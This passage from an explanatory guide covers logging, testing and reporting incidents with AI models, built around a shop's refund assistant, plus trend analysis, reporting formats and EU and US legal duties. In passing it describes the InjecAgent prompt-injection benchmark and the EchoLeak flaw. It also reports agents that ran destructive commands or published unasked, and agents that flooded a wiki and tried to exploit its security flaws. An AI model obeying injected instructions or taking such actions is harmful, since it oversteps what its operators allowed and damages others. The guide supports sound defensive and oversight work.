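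The six incidents don't include I-09, because it prompted the shop to open the entry. Counting the prompting incident every time would make each new hazard look more frequent than it is.

The formula also fails when incidents are not independent. Five of the six gift-card refunds went to one thief, so entering them as six separate events for H-01 would make one person's crimes look like a steady rate. For that hazard, the shop should estimate how often somebody exploits the gap or makes a typing mistake, and separately record how many refunds it loses each time.

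### Safety cases and performance indicators

The UK Ministry of Defence wants the hazard log to be the main source for the *safety case*, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Incidents linked to hazards can count as evidence against that argument.

The standard UL 4600 offers a way to organise this. According to GlobalSpec's *UL Standard for Safety Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), it covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for vehicles that can operate autonomously. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that the standard's *safety performance indicators* compare a measurement with a threshold and give a result of true or false. Each indicator belongs to a claim in the safety case, which it supports while it is true and falsifies if it becomes false. An indicator can become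 false after a long time, so claims need continued checking.

Suppose the shop claims that wrongful refusals cost customers money in fewer than 5 of every 100,000 sessions. The same six incidents give an estimate of 2.8, which supports the claim, or 6.0, which contradicts it, depending on the assumed reporting share. The safety case therefore relies on that assumption, which needs its own indicator.

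A single incident can falsify a claim that something won't happen at all. At launch, the shop's argument about H-01 was roughly that S-01 and S-02 together ensure that refunds reach only the buyer. Both safeguards passed their tests in March and would still have passed them in October. Two assumptions failed instead. The first, that money could leave only by the original payment method, stopped being true when marketing added gift cards. Nobody had written down the second, that whoever logs in is the customer.

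A useful indicator for H-01 would be the daily number of refunds sent to an account or address that isn't in the customer's profile, with a threshold of zero. It would have exceeded that threshold on 1 October, two days before customer A complained. If the shop had switched off gift-card refunds that day, it would have avoided the other five incidents. The March entry lists a similar safeguard that the team identified but did not select, an alert to finance when payee and buyer differ. However, a thief who first changes the address in the profile would not trigger the indicator.

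### Reopening entries after a change

H-01 had a condition for reopening, but nobody in marketing knew about it. The shop can avoid relying on memory if each type of change has a rule and whoever approves the change has to apply it:

| Change | Entries to reopen | Evidence needed to close them again |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor replaces the model | Hazards with a safeguard or a frequency estimate that depends on the model's behaviour | New replays of the linked incidents |
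| Somebody edits the system prompt | Hazards with any instruction in the prompt as a safeguard | Replays with the new prompt |
| Somebody adds or changes a tool | Hazards linked to the tool or to a safeguard inside it | Safeguard tests on the new version, covering anything it can newly do |
| Somebody edits the policy store | Hazards that involve decisions or explanations on that subject | Replays of chats that retrieve the new passage |
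| New customers, countries or ways of paying | Hazards whose assumptions mention them, including entries closed as "out of scope" | A written check of each assumption |

Reopening an entry cancels the earlier acceptance, and somebody has to decide whether the change can go live before the tests are finished. For a hazard rated Serious, the change should usually wait. Reopening an entry doesn't require switching off the assistant.

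The vendor may change a hosted model without telling its customers. To detect this, the shop can run the same set of conversations every week and treat any unexplained shift in the results as a model change. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep a change log for each model version, covering training data, feedback, learning methods and scaffolding. The shop could ask for a summary of this log in its contract with the vendor.

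Applied strictly, these rules might reopen half the log after every punctuation fix in the prompt, and employees would soon start closing entries without reading them. The links limit how many entries are reopened. For example, S-01 is code inside the refund tool, so a new prompt is no reason to retest it. But nobody can fully predict what an update to a language model will affect, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o showed, so with each new model the shop should also test a few hazards that seem unrelated to the change.

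Frequency estimates need similar treatment, because incidents under the old model are weaker evidence about the new one. Suppose the vendor replaces the model when the estimate for H-06 is 2.8 per 100,000 sessions, and four incidents follow in the next 50,000 sessions. If the shop gives the old estimate its full weight of 250,000 sessions, the estimate rises only to 3.7. If it reduces that weight to 50,000 sessions, the estimate rises to 5.4, which is above the threshold in the safety case. The weight is a matter of judgement, so the shop should choose it before seeing the new incidents.

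### Closing entries when the vendor holds the evidence

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, the weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues explain that outsiders would need the change logs for Copilot's defences and for the patch to judge the fix, as well as the unpublished activity logs and reasoning traces. Without these, a company that uses Copilot can record that Microsoft reported a fix, but not that the fix is adequate.

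The shop has the same problem with I-09, since only the vendor can examine the model that cited a 14-day limit. Ezell and colleagues suggest that a severe incident could justify giving investigators secure access to a developer's system. No vendor is likely to arrange that for a 45-euro lamp, so the shop needs rules that work without it:

1. Ask the vendor to preserve its logs as soon as the incident is open, and include the conversation's identifier. OpenAI, for instance, can use a conversation ID to find the relevant logs.
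2. Record the vendor's explanation as a statement, with its date and the model version it refers to, and keep it apart from the causes that the shop has verified.
3. Replay the linked conversations on the version that is supposed to contain the fix.
4. Where possible, add a safeguard outside the model that works whatever the cause was.
5. If the cause remains unknown and no such safeguard exists, keep the hazard open. Somebody with authority can accept the risk until a stated review date.

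The incident and the hazard can close at different times. The shop can close I-09 once customer B has his 45 euros, the evidence is on file and every action has an owner. H-06 stays open until somebody has shown that the safeguards work.

The closure field should also give the reason for closing the entry, such as "fixed, and shop verified the cause", "vendor reports a fix, and shop's replays are clean" or "cause unknown, but safeguard prevents the harm". When the vendor next replaces the model, the shop should first reopen the entries closed for the second reason. For entries closed for the third reason, it only needs to check that the safeguard still works.

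### Finding broken links

Once the links are in a table, anyone who can filter a spreadsheet can look for missing ones. On 12 October, before the administrator had dealt with the complaints, a search of the shop's logs might have produced these results:

| Search | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents without a hazard | I-09 | Nobody has opened H-06 yet |
| Closed hazards with later incidents | H-01, with six | Nobody has reopened it |
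| Incidents without a safeguard link | I-10 | Nobody has asked what should have stopped it |
| Safeguards never tested | S-03, the instruction in the prompt to confirm identity | Shop left it out of the rating, so nobody tested it |
| Safeguards last tested before the latest change to the same tool | S-01 | Tested on refund tool version 2; version 3 is in use |
| Changes that no hazard entry mentions | CH-05 | Marketing added gift cards without a hazard review |

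The last two searches would have given the same results in September, before the thief found the gap. The shop should therefore run them on a schedule and before each release, as well as after incidents.

Software can enforce some of this. *Blueprints of Trust* suggests that a company's release system could block a new version if any hazard lacks a mitigation status or if a guardrail has gone back to an older version. The shop could also block a new refund tool until S-01 passes its test again, but that alone would not have prevented the thefts. The test from 9 March sends other people's account numbers to the tool, and version 3 would have passed by rejecting them all, even though it would send gift-card codes anywhere. Someone still has to check whether the change creates a new way for money to leave.

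These searches also can't detect false links. An employee who wants an empty list can attach every incident to a hazard called "assistant may make mistakes with refunds". Somebody should read a sample of the links every few months, starting with the hazard that has collected the most incidents.

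## Using the log to choose tests and read trends

By mid-October, the shop knows which hazard each incident belongs to and which safeguards failed to stop it. These records can also help the shop decide what to test before the next release and, once it has logged enough incidents, judge whether a kind of harm is becoming more common.

### Turning an incident into a test

A replay shows how often a failure happens. A test adds a pass condition, so a program can run it after every change and report the result without anyone reading the chat. Two of the October incidents call for different kinds of test:

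| Part of the test | I-07: gift-card code sent to a thief | I-09: valid return refused |
|---|---|---|
| What runs | Refund tool alone | Whole assistant, with the real model |
| Starting state | Customer profile with one email address; order for 90 euros | Lamp still within the 30-day return period; policy store as it was on 5 October |
| Input | The request that the model sent to the tool on 1 October | Customer B's messages, with his personal details replaced |
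| Pass condition | Tool sends no code to an address outside the profile | Assistant accepts the return and cites no limit except 30 days |
| Runs per version | 1 | 100 |

The first test leaves out the model because the fix is in ordinary code. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes the general technique, which is to record a trace of the agent's steps, replace the model with a stand-in that behaves reproducibly, and add automatic checks. The result should be the same every time, so one run is enough. The shop also needs a test with the customer's own address, because a tool that never sends anything would pass the first one.

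Before adding a test to its permanent set, the shop should run it on the version that lost the money. If the test passes there, it can't detect the failure. It should pass on the repaired version, and a harmless edit, such as a new greeting, shouldn't change the result. *Chronicle* (2026), which describes a replay tool for agents, reports that an alternative method failed the faulty code, the fix and a harmless edit on all six of its recorded incidents, so a developer couldn't use the results to tell whether the fault was fixed.

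In each of the six incidents, a tool without a guard does something unsafe, and a guarded version corrects it. One agent issues a refund equal to the order number, and the guard is a flat cap on the amount. The cap would stop a refund of 48,213 euros, but in a new shop, order number 112 would still produce a refund of 112 euros. A check against the price paid would catch both. A fix that works only for one incident can easily pass a test built from that incident, so the shop should vary the amounts, products and wording in its tests.

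The test for I-09 is harder to interpret because the model's answers vary. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a tool that runs an agent many times and compares versions with *Fisher's exact test*. Suppose the February model passes all 100 runs and its replacement fails five. If the new model were no worse, five failures among the 200 runs would all be in its half by chance about 3% of the time. That is a good reason to delay the update. But if the shop has 40 such tests and treats any result below 5% as an alarm, it should expect up to two alarms on average even when nothing has changed. It can repeat the tests that raised alarms with new runs before blocking a release.

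*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of tests that includes previously observed failures. The tests would run whenever the model, the prompt templates or the ranking method for retrieved passages changes, and after major updates to the documents. The results would be compared with earlier ones to find broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, ignoring differences in wording.

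Running 200 incident tests 100 times each would take 20,000 conversations for every change. Ordinary software teams often save time by running only the tests that a change could affect, but *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that teams can't tell directly from a change to an agent which test questions it affects. The paper instead estimates the full score from past results and a partial run. It doesn't measure how well this detects regressions, so the shop shouldn't use the method to skip tests for its most serious hazards.

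### Finding what the tests leave out

Incident records can also expose failures that nobody has thought to test for. Kumar and colleagues used their registry to check InjecAgent, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. InjecAgent's 1,054 cases combine 62 attacks with 17 tools that a user might call.

The 1,054 cases, labelled with the registry's categories, covered three of its 12 types of system, which it calls surfaces: 434 resembled enterprise assistants, 434 browser agents and 186 coding agents. The surfaces with no cases include memory stores, multi-agent systems and consumer chatbots. Every case also depended on an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a production database by mistake. The registry has 92 records that involve no attacker, including some in which agents ran destructive commands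 or published something without being asked.

The comparison has several limits. InjecAgent runs in a generic test environment, so the researchers had to decide which product each tool resembled, and others might count a different number of surfaces. The benchmark is designed to test prompt injection, so the missing cases matter only if people treat a good score as evidence of general safety. The number of cases is also a poor measure of coverage, because each additional tool adds 62 cases even if the attacks are the same.

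The registry's totals also don't show which gaps matter most, because they depend heavily on who publishes. One research site was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Kumar and colleagues therefore advise against setting test priorities by the number of records.

The shop can do a similar audit in an afternoon by labelling its incidents and tests with the same categories. Suppose its permanent tests are still the 100 checks from March:

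| What could go wrong | October incidents | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refund goes to someone else's bank account | 0 | 50 |
| Order lookup returns another customer's order | 0 | 50 |
| Thief has a gift-card code sent to his own address | 5 | 0 |
| Customer mistypes the address for a gift-card code | 1 | 0 |
| Assistant refuses a valid return | 1 | 0 |

All seven incidents fall in rows without a test. The shop should keep the 100 older tests even though their rows contain no incidents, because the safeguards they check may have prevented incidents there. The shop should also add rows for near misses and for hazards that haven't yet hurt anyone, starting with the gaps that could cause the most harm.

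### Why counts are not rates

A log's totals depend as much on how people find and report incidents as on how often incidents happen. For example, 38% of records in the Agent Incident Registry involve realised harm, but that figure mostly reflects the registry's mix of sources. The share is 84% for events observed in the wild and 1% for responsible disclosures.

The same problem can create a false pattern between groups. Among the 336 records mentioned above, harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. These shares aren't a fair comparison of how dangerous the systems are, because the records came from different mixtures of sources. Vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, which rarely involve harm, accounted for 76 of the 83 assistant records and 26 of the 59 records about autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues gave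 each group in the full registry the same mixture of sources, the shares with harm were 42% and 45%. Some groups had only one or two records from a given source, so the adjusted figures are rough too.

Mengesha and colleagues explain that the number of incidents can change over time because of changes in reporting, exposure or the harm per unit of exposure. Only a change in harm per unit of exposure means that the system itself has become more or less dangerous.

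Suppose a company sells a refund assistant like the shop's to hundreds of retailers and pools their logs. Incidents rise from 40 in the first year to 90 in the second, while sessions rise from 10 million to 30 million.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 40 | 90 | +125% |
| Sessions | 10 million | 30 million | +200% |
| Incidents per million sessions | 4 | 3 | −25% |

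Incidents have more than doubled, even though the assistant fails less often. The failure rate helps a developer judge the product, but the count also matters because 50 more customers had a bad experience, and the support department needs enough people to help them.

The fall in the rate could also be chance. If incidents are independent, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is

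0.75 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/90)), or about 0.52 to 1.09.

The true rate may therefore have halved, or it may have risen by 9%.

A change in the share of incidents that customers report could matter even more. If customers reported 60% of incidents in the first year and 45% in the second, the true rate was about 6.7 per million in both years. If they reported only 40% in the second year, the true rate rose to 7.5. The company can check for such a change by auditing a random sample of sessions each year, as the shop did for wrongful refusals.

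An incident must pass through more stages to reach a public database. Mengesha and colleagues list six: somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record that survives and report it, and then the database must find the report and consider it within scope. Losses compound across the stages, so if 80% of incidents get through each one, the database captures 26% of the total. If 90% get through each one, it captures 53%, and the recorded count doubles even though the systems are no more dangerous.

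The stages also make some harms more likely to be recorded than others. A chatbot's shocking reply to an English-speaking user can spread on social media within hours. But a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few journalists write in English may never appear in any database.

### The SORT method

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for judging trends from such incomplete data. The analyst first writes a *monitoring question* with four parts, whose initials give the method its name:

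- *Subject*: who or what is at risk;
- *Opportunity*: what exposes them to the harm;
- *Risk event*: the harm to count;
- *Timeframe*: the period.

For the refund assistant, the question might be "Among customers who ask the assistant for a refund they are owed, how many does it refuse per year?" This settles in advance that refusing a late return doesn't count, and that the exposure is valid refund requests rather than all chats.

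The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Each estimate belongs to one of four evidence tiers:

1. direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports;
2. a combination of partial sources;
3. a range supplied by experts;
4. abstention, if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

The weaker of the two estimates determines how confident we can be in the result. Incident databases usually give only a lower bound on harm, since the true number of cases can't be smaller than the number of real cases on record.

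Finally, the analyst compares the change in exposure with the change in harm per unit of exposure:

| | Harm per use falls | Harm per use rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | *Mitigating*: safeguards may be working; keep monitoring | *Escalating*: investigate urgently |
| Exposure falls | *Receding*: extra measures may be unnecessary | *Concentrating*: protect the people still exposed |

If the data don't support either direction, the question is *unclassifiable*. The pooled refund logs would be Mitigating, because the rate fell by a quarter while sessions tripled. The label doesn't measure the size of the harm, so a Mitigating problem can be far worse than an Escalating one.

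A small error can move a question into another box, so the method can also assign a weight to each box. The analyst gives every estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 1.5 means the true value probably lies between the estimate divided by 1.5 and the estimate multiplied by 1.5. A computer then draws thousands of sets of possible values from these ranges and classifies each set.

Suppose the refund company knows its session numbers exactly but gives both incident counts an uncertainty factor of 1.5. The rate falls in about 79% of the draws and rises in 12%. In the rest, it changes by less than about 5%, which the method counts as flat. The method subtracts 12% from 79% to measure how clearly the draws favour one direction. It then splits the resulting 67% between Mitigating and Escalating in proportion to the draws, and the remainder is Unclassifiable. The final weights are 58% Mitigating,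 9% Escalating and 33% Unclassifiable. This is a hopeful sign, but a manager would need another year of data.

### Chatbots, self-driving cars and cyberattacks

The main case study covers conversations in which American users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a reply that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, so the study counts replies rather than injuries. Incident databases were useless for measuring the trend because they contained a few individual cases and some composite stories with enormous estimates.

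Mengesha and colleagues combined other sources instead. They estimated that chatbots had about 34 million weekly users in the US in January 2024 and 243 million by December 2025. OpenAI had reported that, in a given week, 0.15% of its active users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to all chatbots and estimated about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

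They also used OpenAI's figures on its own models to estimate that about 60% of the replies were unsatisfactory until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million bad replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number rose by two-thirds, but the share of conversations with a bad reply fell from 60% to about 33%. The method classifies this trend as Mitigating, with a weight of 58.6%, against 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating.

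The falling rate depends mainly on OpenAI's figures. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad replies, so most errors in the number of users cancel out when they divide harm by exposure. The result still assumes that OpenAI measured its models' replies accurately and that other chatbots improved at the same pace. The weights also treat errors in harm and exposure as independent, which they aren't here. An average can hide worse results for particular groups, and the researchers suggest separate analyses of teenagers and of companion chatbots that play a character.

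Self-driving cars provide better data because US regulators require companies to report certain crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million miles. The rate of reported crashes therefore fell from about 9.4 to just under 5.5 per million miles. The method gives Mitigating a weight of 91%.

The weak point is the 2025 mileage, which the researchers extrapolated from figures published by Waymo, the largest operator. They averaged two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry's mileage, 49% and 68%. Using only the 68% estimate, the industry would have driven about 137 million miles that year, and the rate would be about 7.5. That is still below the 2024 rate, so this uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion.

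The researchers abstained from judging the trend in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies. In the best available dataset, breaches at large companies fell from 117 to 50, but breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and most of the affected organisations were of unknown size. The researchers also had no usable exposure figure, because attackers don't report failed attacks. Abstaining is better than choosing the more convincing-looking of the two trends, and it shows which data someone would have to collect.

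SORT compares two totals, so even with good data, a sharp rise in March followed by a fall in June can look like a steady year. A company with its own log should also plot incidents and exposure by month and mark each new version of the model, prompt or tools.

### Whether incident records reduce failures

Keeping a detailed log is hard to justify if nobody learns from the records. The best-known test of whether people do is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send it voluntary, confidential reports.

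According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the system had received 2.07 million reports by the end of 2023 and sent out 7,436 safety alerts. Some alerts led to specific repairs. After a report about confusing markings, Los Angeles airport said it would repaint and enlarge an "X" on the pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. In another case, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern and promised a correction.

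These examples are good evidence that reports can reveal hazards and lead to fixes, but they don't show how many accidents the fixes prevented. The briefing counts reports, alerts and publications, and doesn't compare what happened with what would have happened without them.

The reports can't provide that comparison either. The FAA says people generally shouldn't use them to study distributions or trends, although they can be very effective for finding hazards and warning signs of accidents. Many events go unreported, and people report for different reasons. Some pilots may file a report because it can protect them from a penalty. Memory is also unreliable. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify the reports, and the FAA's *Business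 Rules* state that less than 20% of them enter the database.

Trends in the number of reports are hard to interpret. Reports grew from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, but this does not mean that flying became 22 times as dangerous. They also fell by 39% in 2020, probably because the pandemic grounded so many aircraft.

NASA also tried to measure incident rates directly, by surveying more than 29,000 pilots between 2001 and 2004. The survey asked about hours and flights as well as incidents, so in principle the answers could be used to calculate rates. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that the National Research Council advised against using the results for rates or trends. The council's review, published by the National Academies, found implausibly large values for both incidents and the amount of flying. Many pilots also seem to have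 rounded their answers, and the reviewers suggested that asking them to check their logbooks would have helped. A company that records sessions automatically avoids at least the rounding problem.

The evidence is weaker for AI. Chronicle shows that a recorded failure can become a test that distinguishes faulty code from a fix, but its six agents are small and simulated, and its claims are limited to them. Kumar and colleagues say their registry can't show whether safeguards work. Sidhu and colleagues warn that collecting information about incidents does not by itself reduce risk. The case for keeping a log therefore rests mainly on specific repairs and on common sense, since people can't fix a problem they don't know about.

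A company can look for better evidence in its own records, but simply comparing incident counts before and after adding tests will usually make the log look more useful than it is. Suppose the company averages four incidents a month and adds tests only after a month with eight. The next month's count will probably be closer to four even if the tests are useless.

The refund company could do better because it serves hundreds of retailers, each with its own prompt and policy documents. It could introduce incident-based tests for a randomly chosen half of them, audit both halves the same way, and compare incidents per million sessions. At three incidents per million and 30 million sessions a year, each half would normally have about 45 incidents. A year would probably be long enough to detect a 50% fall, but not a 25% fall.

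## Reporting and exchanging records outside the organisation

The refund company can compare hundreds of retailers because they all keep their logs in the same format. Records from unrelated companies rarely match this closely, so regulators and anyone else who wants to combine them need a common format.

### Three common formats

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out a reporting format for the OECD. They gathered 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal on product recalls, and kept 29. Ten of the 29 appear in at least three of the sources. The other 19 add details the ten leave out, such as who is submitting the report.

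Seven criteria are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system is related to it;
- information about the submitter;
- supporting material;
- severity;
- type of harm.

The date, the country, the system's name and version, and the organisation behind it are optional because the OECD wants anyone to be able to report an incident. A bystander who sees a robot knock somebody over, for example, may not know who made it. But a report can then be complete without identifying the system or the date of the failure, and nobody could reliably match it with a second report of the same event.

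ETSI, a European standards body, published two related specifications in March 2026. One of them, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), describes a directory of resources rather than a record of incidents. Each entry points to a source of information, such as an incident database, a specification or another directory. Five of the seven fields are required: the format version, the type of resource, its name, its address and a contact. Because directories can list one another, any organisation can run its own without a central registry.

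The incident record itself is in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026). It has 30 fields, which are the OECD's 29 criteria plus the version of the format. The version is required too, so there are eight required fields. Both formats can take a basic account of an incident, but they lose much of what a company needs to investigate one:

| Information | Where it goes in the OECD and ETSI formats | What has no field of its own |
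|---|---|---|
| Cause | How the system is related to the incident, such as "direct cause" or "human error"; links to the training data, the model or other AI systems | The evidence for each cause, and how certain it is |
| Configuration | Name and version of the system | Prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and settings |
| Safeguards | Actions taken in response | Which safeguards failed, held or didn't apply |
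| Links to other records | Web addresses or files, as supporting material | Identifiers of related incidents, hazards and changes |

A company can put the missing details in the field for additional information, but a program can't easily search or compare them there. Perset and Aranda's team accepts that regulators may need further guidelines on causes and mitigations, especially for reporters with privileged access to a system.

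More surprisingly, the Part 2 record in the ETSI format has no field for an incident identifier, even though Part 1 defines a unique one for each incident. A company that uses the format should add its own incident number to the title so that people can tell which record a later correction belongs to.

Developers will also have to repair ETSI's machine-readable schema, the file that defines the format of a valid record. Several commas are missing, so software can't read it as published. The schema also accepts only one type of harm from a fixed list, while the accompanying text lets a reporter choose several or describe another.

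A third format may eventually replace both. At the OECD's request, ISO and IEC are turning the OECD's framework into an international standard, ISO/IEC 25870. The version Garris presented in May 2026 had 36 data elements in five categories. One category is incident analysis, so the standard may have more room for causes than the OECD's framework, with which it is meant to remain compatible. It was still a working draft, with a target date of October 2027, so the elements and the rules on which are required could change.

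*ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, a proposal published by the British standards body BSI, says the standard will not specify when to report an incident, who must report it or who should receive the report. It also says the framework doesn't aim to prove that an AI system caused the incident. An authority would have to investigate that separately.

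### Legal duties and deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires reports of *serious incidents*. In this law, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
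- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* says these include both safety components of certain products and systems for listed uses such as employment, education and law enforcement. The refund assistant is almost certainly not high-risk, and losing a 90-euro refund would hardly count as serious harm to property.

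A company that uses a high-risk system must also report any serious incident it identifies. It must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Some providers have a narrower duty because other EU laws already require similar reports. Under Article 73, for example, makers of medical devices have to report only infringements of fundamental rights.

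Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has since postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until those rules apply.

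The Commission published its guidance and form as drafts and took comments until 7 November 2025, so providers should check for a final version before building a procedure around them. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidance for assuming one system and one occurrence. Its example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and pushed prices up without explicit agreement. The OECD and ETSI formats both have a field for interactions between AI systems, so they could record such a case more easily.

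Providers of general-purpose AI models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable models, already have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance, sets deadlines in days. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, lists these deadlines and the contents of the report.

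In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most advanced models. Legislators amended the New York law after passing it, so developers should work from the current text.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident, once a causal link is established or reasonably likely | Immediately, and at most 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
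| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a model that causes an injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
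| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours; law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

An event that falls outside all four rules may still be reportable under another law. The thief in I-07 could read customer A's order history, so the shop may have had a personal data breach. EU data protection law generally requires a company to notify the regulator of such a breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

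### When an incident is serious enough

The reporting threshold is the hardest part of these rules to apply. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident are undefined or vague, which industry has criticised. Three cases involving OpenAI show how much room for interpretation this leaves.

From 11 May to 2 July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for developers, as a noticeboard. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* cites researchers who counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report, but the Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived.

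Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the law required the report. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and filling a quiet wiki with agents' messages falls far short of serious harm to property. However, the researchers also reported that some agents tried to exploit security flaws in the site. If those attempts amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach, the case might fit the Code of Practice better than it fits the Act's four outcomes.

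OpenAI filed no formal report in a second case, a security incident known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. It adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

The third case is the July breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI also disclosed to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

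Companies that have to report therefore partly decide where the reporting threshold lies. Providers have commercial reasons to set it high, but the possible fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover is a reason to report doubtful cases. Whether or not a company reports, it should log the decision with the date, the facts it had and the name of the person responsible. If the facts change, someone can then review the decision without having to reconstruct it.

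### Filling in a report from the log

The shop could send I-07 to a public database in the OECD format without much extra work. The description would come from the observed behaviour, and the type of harm would be economic. The system's relation to the incident would be "contributing factor", because a thief used a gap in the refund tool. The shop's own severity label, "Negligible", isn't on the OECD's list, which runs from "hazard" to "disaster", so "incident" would be the natural choice. A near miss would be classed as a "hazard".

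The shop would have to add its contact details and decide which supporting material to attach. The full chat contains customer A's name and purchases, so the shop should attach a version with those details removed.

The EU's report on general-purpose models goes further into causes. A provider with a good log could take most of it from these fields:

| Field in the company's log | Item in the EU report | First due |
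|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates, with how exact they are | Start and end of the incident | Initial report |
| People affected and losses | Harm and victims | Initial report |
| Observed behaviour, conditions and action taken | Chain of events | Initial report |
| Configuration snapshot | Model involved | Initial report |
| Evidence | Material that shows the model's involvement | Initial report |
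| Corrective actions | What the provider has done or plans to do | Initial report |
| None | What the provider recommends that the authorities do | Initial report |
| Inputs, outputs and safeguards that failed | Root cause analysis | Final report at the latest |
| Links to near misses and related incidents | Related patterns found by monitoring | Final report at the latest |

The provider has to write the recommendation to the authorities from scratch because an internal log doesn't need one. For example, the provider might suggest that the authorities warn other companies that use the same model.

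The log also needs to include the day the company became aware of the incident, which engineers may not think to record. Article 73's outer time limits for reporting run from that day. If a support employee reads a complaint on Friday and the legal department hears of it the following Wednesday, a two-day deadline may have passed before anyone who knows about the deadline has seen the case.

Regulators don't expect a company to know everything within two days, so Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report, followed by a complete one. The rules for general-purpose models are more detailed. According to act legal, the provider must report what it knows and record which information is missing. It then sends updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

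Suppose a model provider discovers on 1 June that somebody has copied its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The reports might develop like this:

| Report | Due | Start of the incident | How the thief got in | Other copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 6 June | 28 May, estimated from download logs | Unknown; investigation under way | Unknown |
| Intermediate | 4 July | 26 May, confirmed | Stolen employee password, probable | Unknown |
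| Final, if the incident is resolved on 20 July | 18 September | 26 May, confirmed | Stolen employee password, confirmed | None found; search covered three file-sharing sites |

The provider can fill in such a table easily if its log already marks facts as known, estimated or unknown. It should keep every version it sends, because the change from 28 May to 26 May could otherwise look like an attempt to hide something. Act legal would expect the template to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, so the provider should state this at the top. The provider must keep the documentation for at least five years.

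Speed can also conflict with preserving evidence. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system during an investigation in a way that may affect later findings about the incident's cause. A saved configuration snapshot makes it easier to comply, since engineers can experiment on a copy.

### Whether to report near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reports broad support for incident reporting in the AI governance literature, but the proposed systems differ and sometimes conflict. One of the main disagreements is over scope.

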